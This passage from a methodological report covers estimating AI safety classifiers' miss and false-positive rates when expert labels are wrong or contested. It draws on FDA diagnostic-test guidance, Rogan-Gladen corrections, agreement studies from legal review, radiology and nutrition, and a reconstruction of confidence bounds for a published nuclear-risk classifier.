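Developers of medical tests face the same problem when doctors have no certain way to diagnose a disease. The FDA uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Which methods qualify depends on opinion and practice in the medical and regulatory community. If the comparison method does not qualify, the FDA recommends that developers replace the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" with "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", which are calculated the same way but do not imply that the comparison method is correct.

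By this rule, a developer who compares a safety classifier with one chemist's unverified labels should report how often the classifier passes items that the chemist calls hazardous. The data don't support calling that figure a miss rate.

A developer without a reference standard may be able to construct one. FDA suggests that an expert panel write the criteria, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, and work independently of the new test's results. If experts use those results to settle a diagnosis, the comparison will probably favour the new test. This is another reason to hide the classifier's outputs from experts, including those who settle disputed labels.

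The FDA also warns against discrepant resolution. In this practice, the developer compares the new test with an imperfect reference, asks a better judge to review only the cases where the two disagree, and then corrects the reference labels. In the example with the unfamiliar reaction, the classifier and the experts both label the 50 overlooked hazards benign, so the better judge never reviews them. The measured miss rate therefore stays at 2.0% even if that judge is always right.

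Discrepant resolution rechecks only the items where the label and the classifier disagree, so it can correct labels that wrongly count against the classifier. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the only wrong labels left are those that match the classifier's errors, and each of those errors is counted as a correct decision. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements.

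The developer can fix this by having the judge also check a random sample of the agreed items, and then weighting the results to allow for the sampling. In the example, the experts and the classifier agree that 1,045 items are benign. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about five of the overlooked hazards, and the chance that it would contain none is less than 1%.

The judge still has to be reliable. Assuming that a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone compared with that clinician. Walter and Irwig describe the temptation to make this assumption in a review of error rates in medical and epidemiological measurement. Oard and Webber describe estimating assessors' error rates by checking a sample of their labels against those of an authoritative assessor. When a 2010 evaluation of legal search systems used this method, the authoritative assessor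 proved fallible too.

### Correcting the rate when label accuracy is known

If the developer knows how often the experts are wrong, a simple formula can correct the measured share of hazardous items. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease. With imperfect labels, the share of items labelled hazardous is

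q = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π).

Solving for the true share gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The formula fails if Se + Sp = 1, because the experts then label hazardous and benign items as hazardous at the same rate, so their labels give no information about whether an item is hazardous.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the validation study, which measured specificity on only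 32 uninfected people. If the assumed specificity were below 94.7%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which would mean that the assumed value could not be right for this survey.

To correct a classifier's miss rate, the developer applies the formula twice, once to the flagged items and once to the passed ones. In the running example at 1% prevalence, experts who labelled all 98,525 passed items would call about 2.02% of them hazardous. The formula corrects this to 0.02%, or 20 real misses. For the 1,475 flagged items, it corrects the share labelled hazardous from 63.8% to 66.4%, or 980 real hazards. The corrected miss rate is therefore 20 in 1,000 hazards, which matches the true value.

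The correction works only because the example uses the exact label specificity. The next table shows the result when the developer assumes 98% but the true specificity is slightly different.

| True label specificity | Corrected number of misses (truth: 20) | Corrected miss rate (truth: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.1% | −86 | impossible |
| 98.0% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 97.9% | 126 | 11.4% |

The developer would need about 75,000 benign items with labels known to be correct to estimate a specificity of 98% to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. On a balanced test set, a 0.1-point error in specificity moves the corrected miss rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The formula is therefore useful where hazards are common, but nearly useless for finding rare misses in ordinary traffic.

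The correction also assumes that the experts' sensitivity and specificity are the same in the main study as in the validation data, a condition that Edwards and colleagues stress. Experts tested on clear-cut textbook cases will probably do worse on the items that a classifier finds difficult. The two-part correction also requires experts to recognise hazards equally well among flagged and passed items, which is the independence assumption again. If the classifier passes mainly the hazards that experts also overlook, the corrected rate will still be too low.

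### Estimating label accuracy without knowing the truth

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a researcher can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who is ill. Such methods are called latent-class models because they treat each item's true status as a hidden variable. They estimate the error rates that best explain the observed verdicts.

One table of two raters' verdicts gives three independent numbers, too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's false-positive and false-negative rates. Hui and Walter, working with diagnostic tests, apply both tests in two populations with different prevalences. Two tables give six numbers, and if each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second prevalence is the only added unknown, for a total of six. The equations have two solutions, which differ by swapping the ill and the healthy.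 The researcher picks between them by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimates that prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to these estimates. Greenberg and Jekel's simpler approach, which treats the Mantoux test as perfect, estimated that the Tine test misses 3.4% of cases, so the more elaborate model made little difference at such extreme prevalences.

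*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a study from veterinary medicine, sets out the assumptions behind this approach. There must be at least two populations, each test must be equally accurate in all of them, and the tests must err independently given the true status. The last two assumptions are doubtful for experts who label text. A chemist who reads mostly harmless text may apply a different standard from one who reads a set full of hazards, as Uebersax's objection to simple models of diagnosis implies. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two chemists with the same training and guideline judge on much the same basis. Two skin tests arguably share a basis too, although the culture results suggest that the method did well anyway.

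A developer can't check these assumptions by how well the model fits the data, because a model with six unknowns normally fits six numbers perfectly whether or not the assumptions are true.

Adding a third rater removes the need for a second population, since the verdicts of three raters on one set of items supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. But the estimates can be wrong if the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two chemists and the classifier rate 500 hazardous and 500 benign items. All three treat 100 of the hazardous items as if they were benign, and otherwise each errs independently 1% of the time. Their verdicts then follow the same pattern as if those 100 items were benign. The resulting estimates would be that 40% of the items are hazardous and that the classifier misses 1% of them, when in fact half the items are hazardous and the classifier misses about 21%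 of them.

No analysis of those verdicts could reveal the mistake, however many items the three raters labelled. The FDA considers this the more troublesome weakness of such models, because different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates. It recommends reporting the range of results under several sets of assumptions. For a certified claim, the developer would have to use the worst result in that range.

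### Bounds that need only a floor on label quality

A developer who doesn't know the label sensitivity exactly may still be able to defend a minimum. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use such a minimum to extend one of their 2026 theorems to imperfect labels. Suppose that experts recognise a hazardous item with probability at least s, whichever item it is, and that their labelling mistakes on different items are independent. If a share η of the unflagged pool is truly hazardous, the experts will label at least s·η of it hazardous. An upper bound U on the share they would label hazardous is therefore also an upper bound on s·η, which gives

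η ≤ U / s.

In the example of 300 unflagged sentences, none of which the expert labelled relevant, the simple binomial upper bound was 856 missed sentences. The bound rises to about 900 if the expert recognises at least 95% of relevant sentences, and to about 1,710 if the expert recognises at least 50%. The developer does not need to know the labels' specificity, because wrongly labelling irrelevant sentences as relevant only loosens the bound. The bound remains valid but can become too loose to be useful, as with the 262 false hazards in the chemistry classifier's unflagged pool.

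The division doesn't work for recall or the miss rate. To bound recall from below, the developer also needs a lower bound on how many relevant sentences the filter caught, and irrelevant sentences wrongly labelled relevant inflate that number. In the example, the expert labelled 100 of 500 flagged sentences relevant. An expert who wrongly labels 20% of irrelevant sentences relevant would be expected to produce the same count even if none of the 500 were relevant. A lower bound on sensitivity does not rule this out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that the recall result needs either adjudicated labels or a further assumption, such as a known lower bound on specificity.

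The same limit applies to the simplest test in this field, 149 hazardous items with no misses. The calculation behind this test assumes a random sample of truly hazardous items, but a sample of items that experts have labelled hazardous includes some benign items and leaves out the hazards that the experts overlook.

The floor is also hard to justify. Experts who recognise 95% of all hazards may recognise far fewer of those that a classifier missed, because the same items tend to be difficult for both. If experts recognise only half of the missed hazards, the developer has to divide by 0.5, so their average sensitivity on a general test set is the wrong divisor. The developer could get better evidence by taking known hazards that the classifier fails to flag, hiding them among the other unflagged items, and counting how many the experts find.

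### When experts disagree about where the line is

All of these corrections assume that each item has a right label that the experts sometimes fail to give. That assumption fits a chemist who overlooks a reagent, but it fits poorly when two chemists read the same paragraph and disagree about whether gathering published steps of a synthesis into one procedure adds enough to be hazardous. Neither has made a mistake, and a third chemist's vote would only show which opinion is more common.

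*Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) found both kinds of disagreement in judgements of whether web pages are relevant to a search. Crowd workers gave a reason with each judgement, and the researchers used these reasons to classify the workers' disagreements with the original assessors at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Many of the dissenting judgements seemed valid and plausible, and in many cases the original assessor had made an error. Relevance is a looser idea than chemical hazard, so the mix may differ for safety labels, but asking for reasons would work there too. If an expert changes her verdict when a colleague points out a detail, the first verdict was an error, but if she understands his reasons and still disagrees, the label is contested.

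A more precise written rule can settle some contested items in advance. For example, a rule that counts any complete procedure for a listed chemical as hazardous, even if it is already published, would turn the chemists' dispute into a question of fact. No rule covers every case, so a developer still has to choose what to score the classifier against for the remaining items.

Suppose two chemists label 1,000 items. After discussion, they agree that 450 are hazardous and 450 are benign, but they still disagree on the other 100. Chemist A calls 80 of these contested items hazardous, and chemist B calls the other 20 hazardous. The classifier passes 9 of the agreed hazards and flags 2 of the agreed benign items. Of the contested items, it passes 40 of the 80 that A calls hazardous and 10 of the 20 that B calls hazardous.

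| How the developer treats the contested items | Apparent miss rate | Apparent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use chemist A's labels | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Use chemist B's labels | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Count each as half hazardous and half benign | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Count all as hazardous | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| Count all as benign | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Drop them | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Dropping the contested items gives both the lowest miss rate and the lowest false-positive rate in the table, although no consistent set of labels would produce both. This makes the classifier look better than it is, because classifiers usually make most of their mistakes on borderline items. The FDA makes the same objection to medical studies that include only very healthy and very ill patients, since leaving out the difficult cases overstates how well a test will perform in use.

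A developer can still legitimately report results on only the items the experts agree on, as long as they state that restriction. "The classifier misses 2% of the items that both chemists call hazardous" is true of these data. The developer also has to report how many items they left out, here a tenth of the test set, and the 2% figure doesn't measure how the classifier treats borderline requests in practice.

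Scoring against each expert separately shows how much the result depends on who did the labelling, and when no classifier could meet the target. If the chemistry classifier passes one of the 80 items that only chemist A calls hazardous, it makes a miss by A's labels. If it flags one, it makes a false positive by B's. Its limits of 2% and 0.5% allow at most 10 misses against A's labels and 2 false positives against B's, so no classifier could meet the limits against both chemists' labels. The developer would have to choose a standard or loosen the claim.

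The third row of the table scores the classifier against the distribution of verdicts. Its miss rate is the chance that the classifier passes an item, given that an expert chosen at random from the group calls the item hazardous. With ten experts, an item that seven call hazardous would count as 70% hazardous, which keeps information that a majority vote discards. The exact binomial bound cannot be computed from fractional labels, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari solve a similar problem with reworded versions of an item by scoring only one version, drawn at random. A developer could draw one expert's verdict per item in the same way. Test items each labelled by one randomly assigned expert are therefore enough for a valid bound on this miss rate. This takes half as many labels as double labelling, but it would not show how many labels are contested.

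For a safety claim, the fourth and fifth rows are probably the most useful. When a new test itself returns unclear results, the FDA suggests a similar approach, with one set of figures that counts them as positive and another that counts them as negative. Doing this with the contested labels gives a miss rate between 2.0% and 10.7% and a false-positive rate between 0.4% and 9.5%. For the claim to hold whichever chemist is right, a developer would have to certify the upper end of each range, using the bounds for 59 misses in 550 items and 52 false positives in 550.

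## How often experts agree: studies in law, medicine, chemistry and biology

The effect of wrong and contested labels depends on how often experts disagree. This section starts with legal document review because researchers there have measured both disagreement and sampling error on the same documents.

### An expert and a review team on the same 1,000 documents

In 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two products from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. The task was to find the responsive documents, meaning those the other side in a lawsuit has asked for. Relativity Assisted Learning (RAL) uses machine learning to choose which documents human reviewers read next, while aiR uses a generative AI model to label each document according to written instructions. A subject expert independently reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and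 labelled 73 of them responsive.

Measured against the expert, RAL had a recall of 64.4% (two-sided 95% interval 52.3% to 75.3%) and aiR had a recall of 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%). RAL had higher precision, at 39.2% compared with 28.6% for aiR. The two recall intervals don't overlap, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why aiR found a much larger share of the responsive documents.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the gap to disagreement between people. The RAL process produced a document only if a team of junior contract lawyers also coded it responsive, whereas nobody checked what aiR selected. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers called responsive. These percentages and the overlap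 index of 0.322 between the expert and the lawyers imply the following counts.

| | Expert: responsive | Expert: not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: responsive | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| Lawyers: not responsive | 25 | 851 | 876 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 90%, and kappa is about 0.44.

A process that produces only what these lawyers accept can find at most 48 of the expert's 73 documents, or 66%, however good its software is. RAL found 47, and Cormack and Grossman describe its 64% as the highest recall possible given the disagreement. When they applied the lawyers' filter to aiR, its recall fell to 59.5%. Without the filter, RAL's recall was 97.2%, which is less impressive given that RAL had sent the lawyers 34,409 documents, 76% of the collection.

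A larger sample would have narrowed the interval around RAL's 64% but would not have raised the ceiling. The same ceiling applies to a safety classifier if human reviewers must confirm its flags before anything is blocked, or if one group of experts labels the training data and another labels the test set. A classifier that copied the contract lawyers perfectly would have a miss rate of 34% when scored against the expert's labels. One that copied the expert perfectly would have a miss rate of 61% when scored against the lawyers' labels.

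These percentages are uncertain. The 34% comes from 25 disagreements in 73 documents, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 23% to 46%. The data come from one lawsuit, one review team and one expert, and the documents were not a random sample of the 1.4 million in the collection. Cormack and Grossman also developed the machine-learning method that they rank above both products, which is a reason for caution about their rankings, but the disagreement figures do not depend on that method.

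### Earlier legal studies

Cormack and Grossman compare this overlap with figures from earlier studies. The last column of the next table shows each overlap converted to agreement on the positive label.

| Pair of reviews | Overlap index | Agreement on the positive label |
|---|---|---|
| One state archivist, twice: legal hold | 0.806 | 89% |
| One state archivist, twice: restricted record | 0.642 | 78% |
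| One state archivist, twice: public record | 0.602 | 75% |
| Retired analysts: primary assessor and assessor B | 0.350 | 52% |
| Redgrave: expert and contract lawyers | 0.322 | 49% |
| Retired analysts: primary assessor and assessor A | 0.295 | 46% |
| Justice Department request: original review and team A | 0.163 | 28% |
| Justice Department request: original review and team B | 0.158 | 27% |

The archivist judged the same records at two different times. Of the records he called public at least once, he called 40% public only once. A classifier that agreed with him as well as he agreed with himself would appear to miss about a quarter of the public records. Chemists may be more consistent, but a developer can't know that without asking an expert to label the same items twice.

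In the Justice Department study, lawyers had reviewed documents for a "second request", the department's demand for more information about a proposed merger. Two new teams of lawyers, A and B, then reviewed documents from the same case. Raw agreement was 75.5% between the original review and team A, 72.0% between the original review and team B, and 70.2% between the two new teams (Grossman and Cormack, 2012, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*). The kappas for the same three pairs were 0.16, 0.15 and 0.24 (Webber, 2012, *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*). The new teams therefore had the lowest raw agreement but the highest kappa. Webber also reports agreement on the positive label of 36% and 35% for the two pairs that include the original review. These figures are higher than those implied by the overlaps in the table, but they are still very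 low for lawyers doing their ordinary work.

Agreement was somewhat higher in an early study at TREC, a series of search evaluations. Three assessors judged the same documents, and the kappas between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.51.

### Ambiguity or human error

Reviewers can disagree because someone made a mistake or because the item is truly contested. Grossman and Cormack argue that most disagreements in legal review are mistakes. They begin with a game in which eleven volunteers, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, picked out which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. The height and width of every T differed by more than 5%, so each question had a definite answer. Some pairs of players agreed on only 12% of the letters. Two players agreed on all 25 because neither marked any T as taller, but both were wrong about 36% of them.

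In TREC's 2009 legal evaluation, law students or contract attorneys coded about 7,000 documents for each of seven mock requests. The competing teams could appeal any decision to a senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, who made the final ruling. The Topic Authorities reversed 89% of the appealed decisions.

*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), an earlier version of the study, put the first reviewers' accuracy at about 95%, because teams had appealed only 5% of their decisions. The Topic Authorities reversed far more of the "responsive" labels (28.8%) than of the "not responsive" ones (2.6%). Of the documents whose final label was "responsive", the first reviewers had missed 22%. TREC had deliberately oversampled documents on which the teams disagreed, so these rates do not describe the whole collection.

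For each request, Grossman or Cormack then reread up to 50 reversed decisions of each kind, about 620 in all. They judged the Topic Authority clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and found about 5% arguable. Some of the first reviewers' mistakes were plain. For a request about the destruction of documents, a reviewer had missed a message whose writer expected to be shredding until 11 in the morning. For a request about fantasy football, a reviewer had missed a message asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. Grossman and Cormack had expected ambiguity to be the main cause of the disagreements, which makes the result more credible.

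It probably still understates ambiguity. The article describes no blinding for this rereading, and a person who knows that a senior lawyer has reversed a decision may find the answer clearer than it was. A smaller check in the same article supports this doubt. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about document destruction. Cormack reread a sample of her rulings, marked nine as arguable and disagreed outright with one. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing any earlier verdict. She gave a firm answer on eight of the nine arguable documents, and three of those answers contradicted her original rulings. Ten documents chosen because they were contentious can't give an error rate, but they show that an expert can confidently contradict her own earlier label on a borderline item.

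The Topic Authorities had also written guidelines that settled many doubtful cases in advance, for example by excluding messages about sports other than football. It is easier to judge whether a message mentions football than whether a paragraph would help someone make a nerve agent. Ambiguous items therefore probably account for a larger share of experts' disagreements on hazard labels than on these requests.

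### Instructions, discussion and shared definitions

If reviewers make mistakes because their instructions are vague, longer instructions should help. Webber tested this on the request about document destruction. Two final-year high school students, working as interns, labelled about 234 documents using only the one-sentence request, and about the same number using five pages of guidelines. The Topic Authority had written the guidelines after dozens of hours of discussion with the competing teams. Half the documents were relevant, and teams had appealed most of the documents. At the end, the students reviewed batches of both sets again together. The table gives the kappas.

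| | One-sentence request | Five-page guidelines | Request, after joint review | Guidelines, after joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Student A and the official labels | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Student B and the official labels | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

The guidelines made no significant difference to agreement with the official labels, which rose for one student and fell for the other. The published paper, *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), reports the same conclusion. Webber had planned for enough documents to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.23 in kappa, so the experiment may have missed a smaller benefit. He also cautions that one topic, one set of guidelines and two assessors may not be typical.

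After the joint review, the students agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their kappas with the official labels stayed below 0.7. If half the documents in a set are relevant, a kappa of 0.68 means that about 16% of labels differ from the official ones. The students' high kappa with each other was not evidence of accuracy, because they had settled their differences together and their errors were no longer independent. A developer should therefore calculate agreement from the labels that experts gave before any discussion.

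Webber also compares the students with TREC's professional reviewers, whose kappa with the Topic Authority was 0.320 across all documents. He concludes that the work doesn't require legal training. But the students worked on a balanced set, which tends to raise kappa, and this weakens the comparison.

Training with feedback may raise agreement more than written rules do. Webber's talk describes a study in which six master's students in information science rejudged 2,772 TREC documents over six months. They began with a trial set, received corrections and met regularly. Their kappa was 0.69, well above the 0.45 to 0.51 of the early TREC study. Some of the gain may come from the students adopting each other's views.

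Lawyers who already share definitions also agree fairly well. *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) studied nine in-house lawyers at Kira Systems, which makes contract-review software. Each lawyer highlighted passages on five topics, such as change of control and exclusivity, in 50 short contracts. Mean kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.77 between groups of lawyers with more and less experience, and were 0.67 between the lawyers and a reference annotator who co-wrote the study.

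Roegiest and McNulty call this an "optimistic" estimate because all nine lawyers knew the company's own definitions. The scoring was also lenient, since any overlap between two highlighted passages counted as agreement. Even with a kappa that Landis and Koch would call "substantial", the lawyers missed 25% to 29% of the passages that the reference annotator had marked. Some of these misses may be due to the study's rule against correcting earlier work, which all the participants said was not how they normally reviewed.

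The researchers trained a separate model on each lawyer's highlights and ran the models on 20 new contracts. The models' outputs agreed about as much as the lawyers' highlights had, with mean kappas from 0.64 to 0.74. Each model had evidently learned its own lawyer's criteria for what to highlight.

### Safety judgements in medicine

A relevance label records what a document is about. Some medical labels are closer to hazard labels, because they require an expert to judge what would happen if someone acted on a text.

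Wind, Nguyen and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions for *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). A board-certified radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options in three ways. "High-risk" meant that acting on the option could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. "Unsafe" meant that the option directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. "Contradiction" meant that it conflicted with a short explanation written for the question. A radiologist with six years' experience but no board certification then labelled all the options under the same written rules, without seeing the original labels. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

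| Label | Certified radiologist applied it to | Uncertified radiologist applied it to | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on the positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 33.4% | 69.0% | 59.8% | 0.29 | 61% |
| Unsafe | 9.8% | 20.5% | 79.4% | 0.22 | 32% |
| Contradiction | 39.5% | 3.8% | 61.7% | 0.05 | 12% |

These differences ran mostly in one direction. The certified radiologist called 289 options high-risk. The uncertified radiologist agreed on 269 of those and flagged about 328 more. Wind and colleagues conclude that the two agreed on the clearest risks but used different thresholds for borderline options.

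Each radiologist's measured accuracy depends on whose labels serve as the reference. Judged against the certified radiologist's labels, the uncertified one has a label sensitivity of 93% and a label specificity of 43%. Judged against the uncertified radiologist's labels, the certified one has a label sensitivity of 45% and a label specificity of 93%. If every option has one right label, at least a fifth of the high-risk verdicts, averaged over the two radiologists, must be wrong.

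The two radiologists agreed least on the contradiction label, although it seems the most factual of the three. Both said afterwards that they had understood the rule identically, and the paper attributes the difference to a stricter threshold. That explanation is hard to believe, because one of them used the label ten times as often as the other. They may, for instance, have differed on whether evidence for one diagnosis contradicts all the others. Asking experts whether they understood a rule is evidently a poor way to check that they apply it the same way.

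The choice of coefficient again affects which label looks most reliable. "High-risk" has the highest kappa. The paper also reports a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, which for two categories equals twice the raw agreement minus one. By that measure, "unsafe" scores higher, at 0.59 against 0.20 for "high-risk".

Wind and colleagues write that the disagreement does not affect their main results, because those rest on one consistent set of labels. Consistent labels help with comparisons between AI models, but they do not make the absolute rates correct. Without added evidence, the models chose a wrong option for 26.5% of the questions on average. By the certified radiologist's labels, 12.0% of their answers were high-risk errors. The uncertified radiologist flagged twice as many options, so the high-risk rate would probably be considerably higher by those labels, though it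 could not exceed 26.5%. A developer who publishes an error rate from one expert's labels has the same problem and cannot detect it without a second expert.

*IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026), a nutrition benchmark, separates factual from safety judgements more cleanly, because the same people made both about the same answers. A registered dietitian and two nutritionists independently rated the factual accuracy, completeness and clinical safety of 50 answers from AI models to questions about Indonesian patients, using a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for all three raters and, for one pair, a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones.

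| What the raters scored | Weighted kappa, one pair | Alpha, all three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.780 | 0.592 |
| Completeness | 0.752 | 0.712 |
| Clinical safety | 0.160 | 0.250 |

The three raters were using different standards for safety, as the radiologists were, because their average safety scores differed by up to 1.72 points on a five-point scale. The low kappa for safety therefore can't be explained only by nearly all the answers being safe.

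The AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the raters on accuracy and completeness almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its weighted kappa for safety was 0.133. Fatyanosa and colleagues therefore treat all the benchmark's safety scores as unvalidated. A developer who used a language model to label more items for safety cheaply could not have checked those labels against these experts, because the experts did not agree with each other.

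The raters also looked for faults in the benchmark's reference answers, each written by a single nutritionist. They objected to 5 of 50, or 10%, and the exact upper bound for that result is about 20%. The faults were concrete, such as percentages of carbohydrate, fat and protein that did not add up to 100, so they look more like human error than differences of opinion. Two of the three raters had written some of the reference answers, which may have made them less critical.

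### Grading what a biology answer discloses

Experts may find it easier to agree on what a text contains than on how dangerous it is. Zhu, Liu and Gu (*BioDisclose*, 2026) use this idea to test whether AI systems reveal restricted biomedical information. They wrote 480 prompts based on 24 scenarios and collected 2,400 answers from five systems. Each answer gets one of four levels: refusal, general concepts, technical details such as quantities or partial steps, or a complete procedure. They also listed five critical details for each scenario that would make an answer more useful to someone with bad intentions.

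A program assigned the levels. To check it, two annotators independently labelled a subset of answers that covered every AI system, subject area, prompting style and predicted level. They also marked which of the five critical details each answer disclosed. They did not see the program's output, and their disagreements were adjudicated only after both had finished. This procedure is also sound for a safety classifier's test set, and it preserves the annotators' original labels for measuring agreement.

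The annotators, however, had an easier task than the experts who label most hazard data. The researchers had already decided whether the subject was dangerous and which details mattered when they wrote the scenarios, and they gave the annotators a description of the restricted objective and a list of the critical details. Zhu and colleagues also note that their levels do not show whether an answer is correct or would be enough for a particular person to act on.

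Two experts could therefore agree on every answer's level and still often disagree about which answers are hazardous. By the program's grading, 49.2% of the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro contained at least technical details, and 5.8% contained a complete procedure. If one expert considered any technical detail hazardous and another considered only a complete procedure hazardous, they would disagree on 43.4% of that system's answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, which disclosed much less, they would disagree on 9.0%.

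None of these studies measured whether chemists or biologists agree that a scientific text is hazardous or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful work). The developer of the chemistry classifier would therefore have to measure agreement on its own items instead of adopting a coefficient from one of these studies.

### What predicts agreement

The studies differ in their measures and in how common the positive label was, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between them. In the nutrition study, which offers the clearest such comparison, the same raters judging the same answers agreed well about facts and hardly at all about safety. A developer can therefore ask experts for the checkable parts of a judgement, such as whether a text names a reagent or gives a reaction temperature, and apply a written rule to turn those answers into a hazard label. Experts still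 have to defend the rule, but they can argue about it once instead of for each item.

The radiologists' contradiction label shows that a question can sound checkable when it isn't. A pilot would have exposed the problem with little effort. If two experts label the same 100 items and one flags 33 while the other flags 69, the developer can see from those counts, though not from kappa alone, that one expert has a lower threshold for flagging than the other.

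The effect of the experts' background is less clear. The more and less experienced lawyers in the due-diligence study agreed about equally well with one another and with the reference annotator. The two radiologists differed greatly. Wind and colleagues link this to the radiologists' levels of experience, but with only one person at each level, nobody can separate the effect of certification from that of personal judgement.

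In several of these cases, the more senior person used the positive label less often. The Redgrave expert called 73 documents responsive where the contract lawyers called 124, and the certified radiologist flagged half as many high-risk options as the uncertified one. The Topic Authorities' rulings at TREC also reduced the number of responsive documents, from 5,386 to 4,934. If junior chemists similarly label more texts hazardous than senior chemists would, a classifier trained on senior chemists' labels will appear to miss more hazardous texts when it is tested on junior chemists' labels. The pattern was reversed for the contradiction label, so it would need to be tested among chemists.

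Every request at TREC went through the same process, but the share of "responsive" labels that the Topic Authorities reversed varied greatly with subject matter. They reversed 2.5% for the request about fantasy football and 60.2% for one about "prepay transactions", a kind of structured commodity deal. Technical difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference, because they reversed only 6.6% for a request about transactions under a particular accounting standard. Some of the variation may also have come from how readily the teams appealed.

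A chemistry test set is likely to vary in the same way, with some families of hazard that experts recognise easily and others that they dispute. One overall kappa would average these, and a developer could raise it just by adding easy items. Reporting agreement for each family would show where the labels are weak. Double-labelling more of the items that score close to the classifier's threshold would also show this, if the developer reports agreement on those items separately from agreement on a random sample.

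## What developers' published test results support

AI developers rarely publish the counts behind their classifiers' error rates. A reader can sometimes recover the counts from the percentages, at least roughly, and calculate a bound. The bounds below are calculated from published figures and were not stated by the developers. The upper bounds are exact, one-sided and at 95% confidence.

### A nuclear classifier with no false positives

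In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from benign ones about energy, medicine or policy. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. The company reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and overall accuracy of 96.2% on synthetic prompts. It wrote only that it had generated "hundreds" of prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

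These figures are enough to estimate how many harmful and benign prompts the test contained. With no false positives, every error is a missed harmful prompt. Misses make up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) must have been harmful. If the total was just over 300, only 12 misses would match the rounded percentages, because 11 would mean at most 293 prompts and 13 at least 338. In that case, the test had 312 to 320 prompts, of which 229 to 233 were harmful and 79 to 91 were benign.

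| | Items (reconstructed) | Errors | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | about 231 | 12 | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate | about 80 | 0 | 0% | 3.7% |

The reconstruction assumes that FedScoop's count and Anthropic's percentages describe the same test.

Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 50 would make no errors on a set of 80 about 20% of the time. Showing that the false-positive rate was at most 0.5% would have taken 598 benign prompts, more than seven times as many.

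The gap between a false-positive rate of 0% and one of 3.7% matters most where concerning conversations are rare. Suppose that 1% of nuclear conversations are concerning and that both error rates are at their upper bounds. Of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag about 917 concerning ones and 3,660 benign ones, so only a fifth of its flags would be correct. The accuracy figure adds little because it depends on the test's unusual mix of prompts. Concerning prompts made up 73% of the test, so a program that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate.

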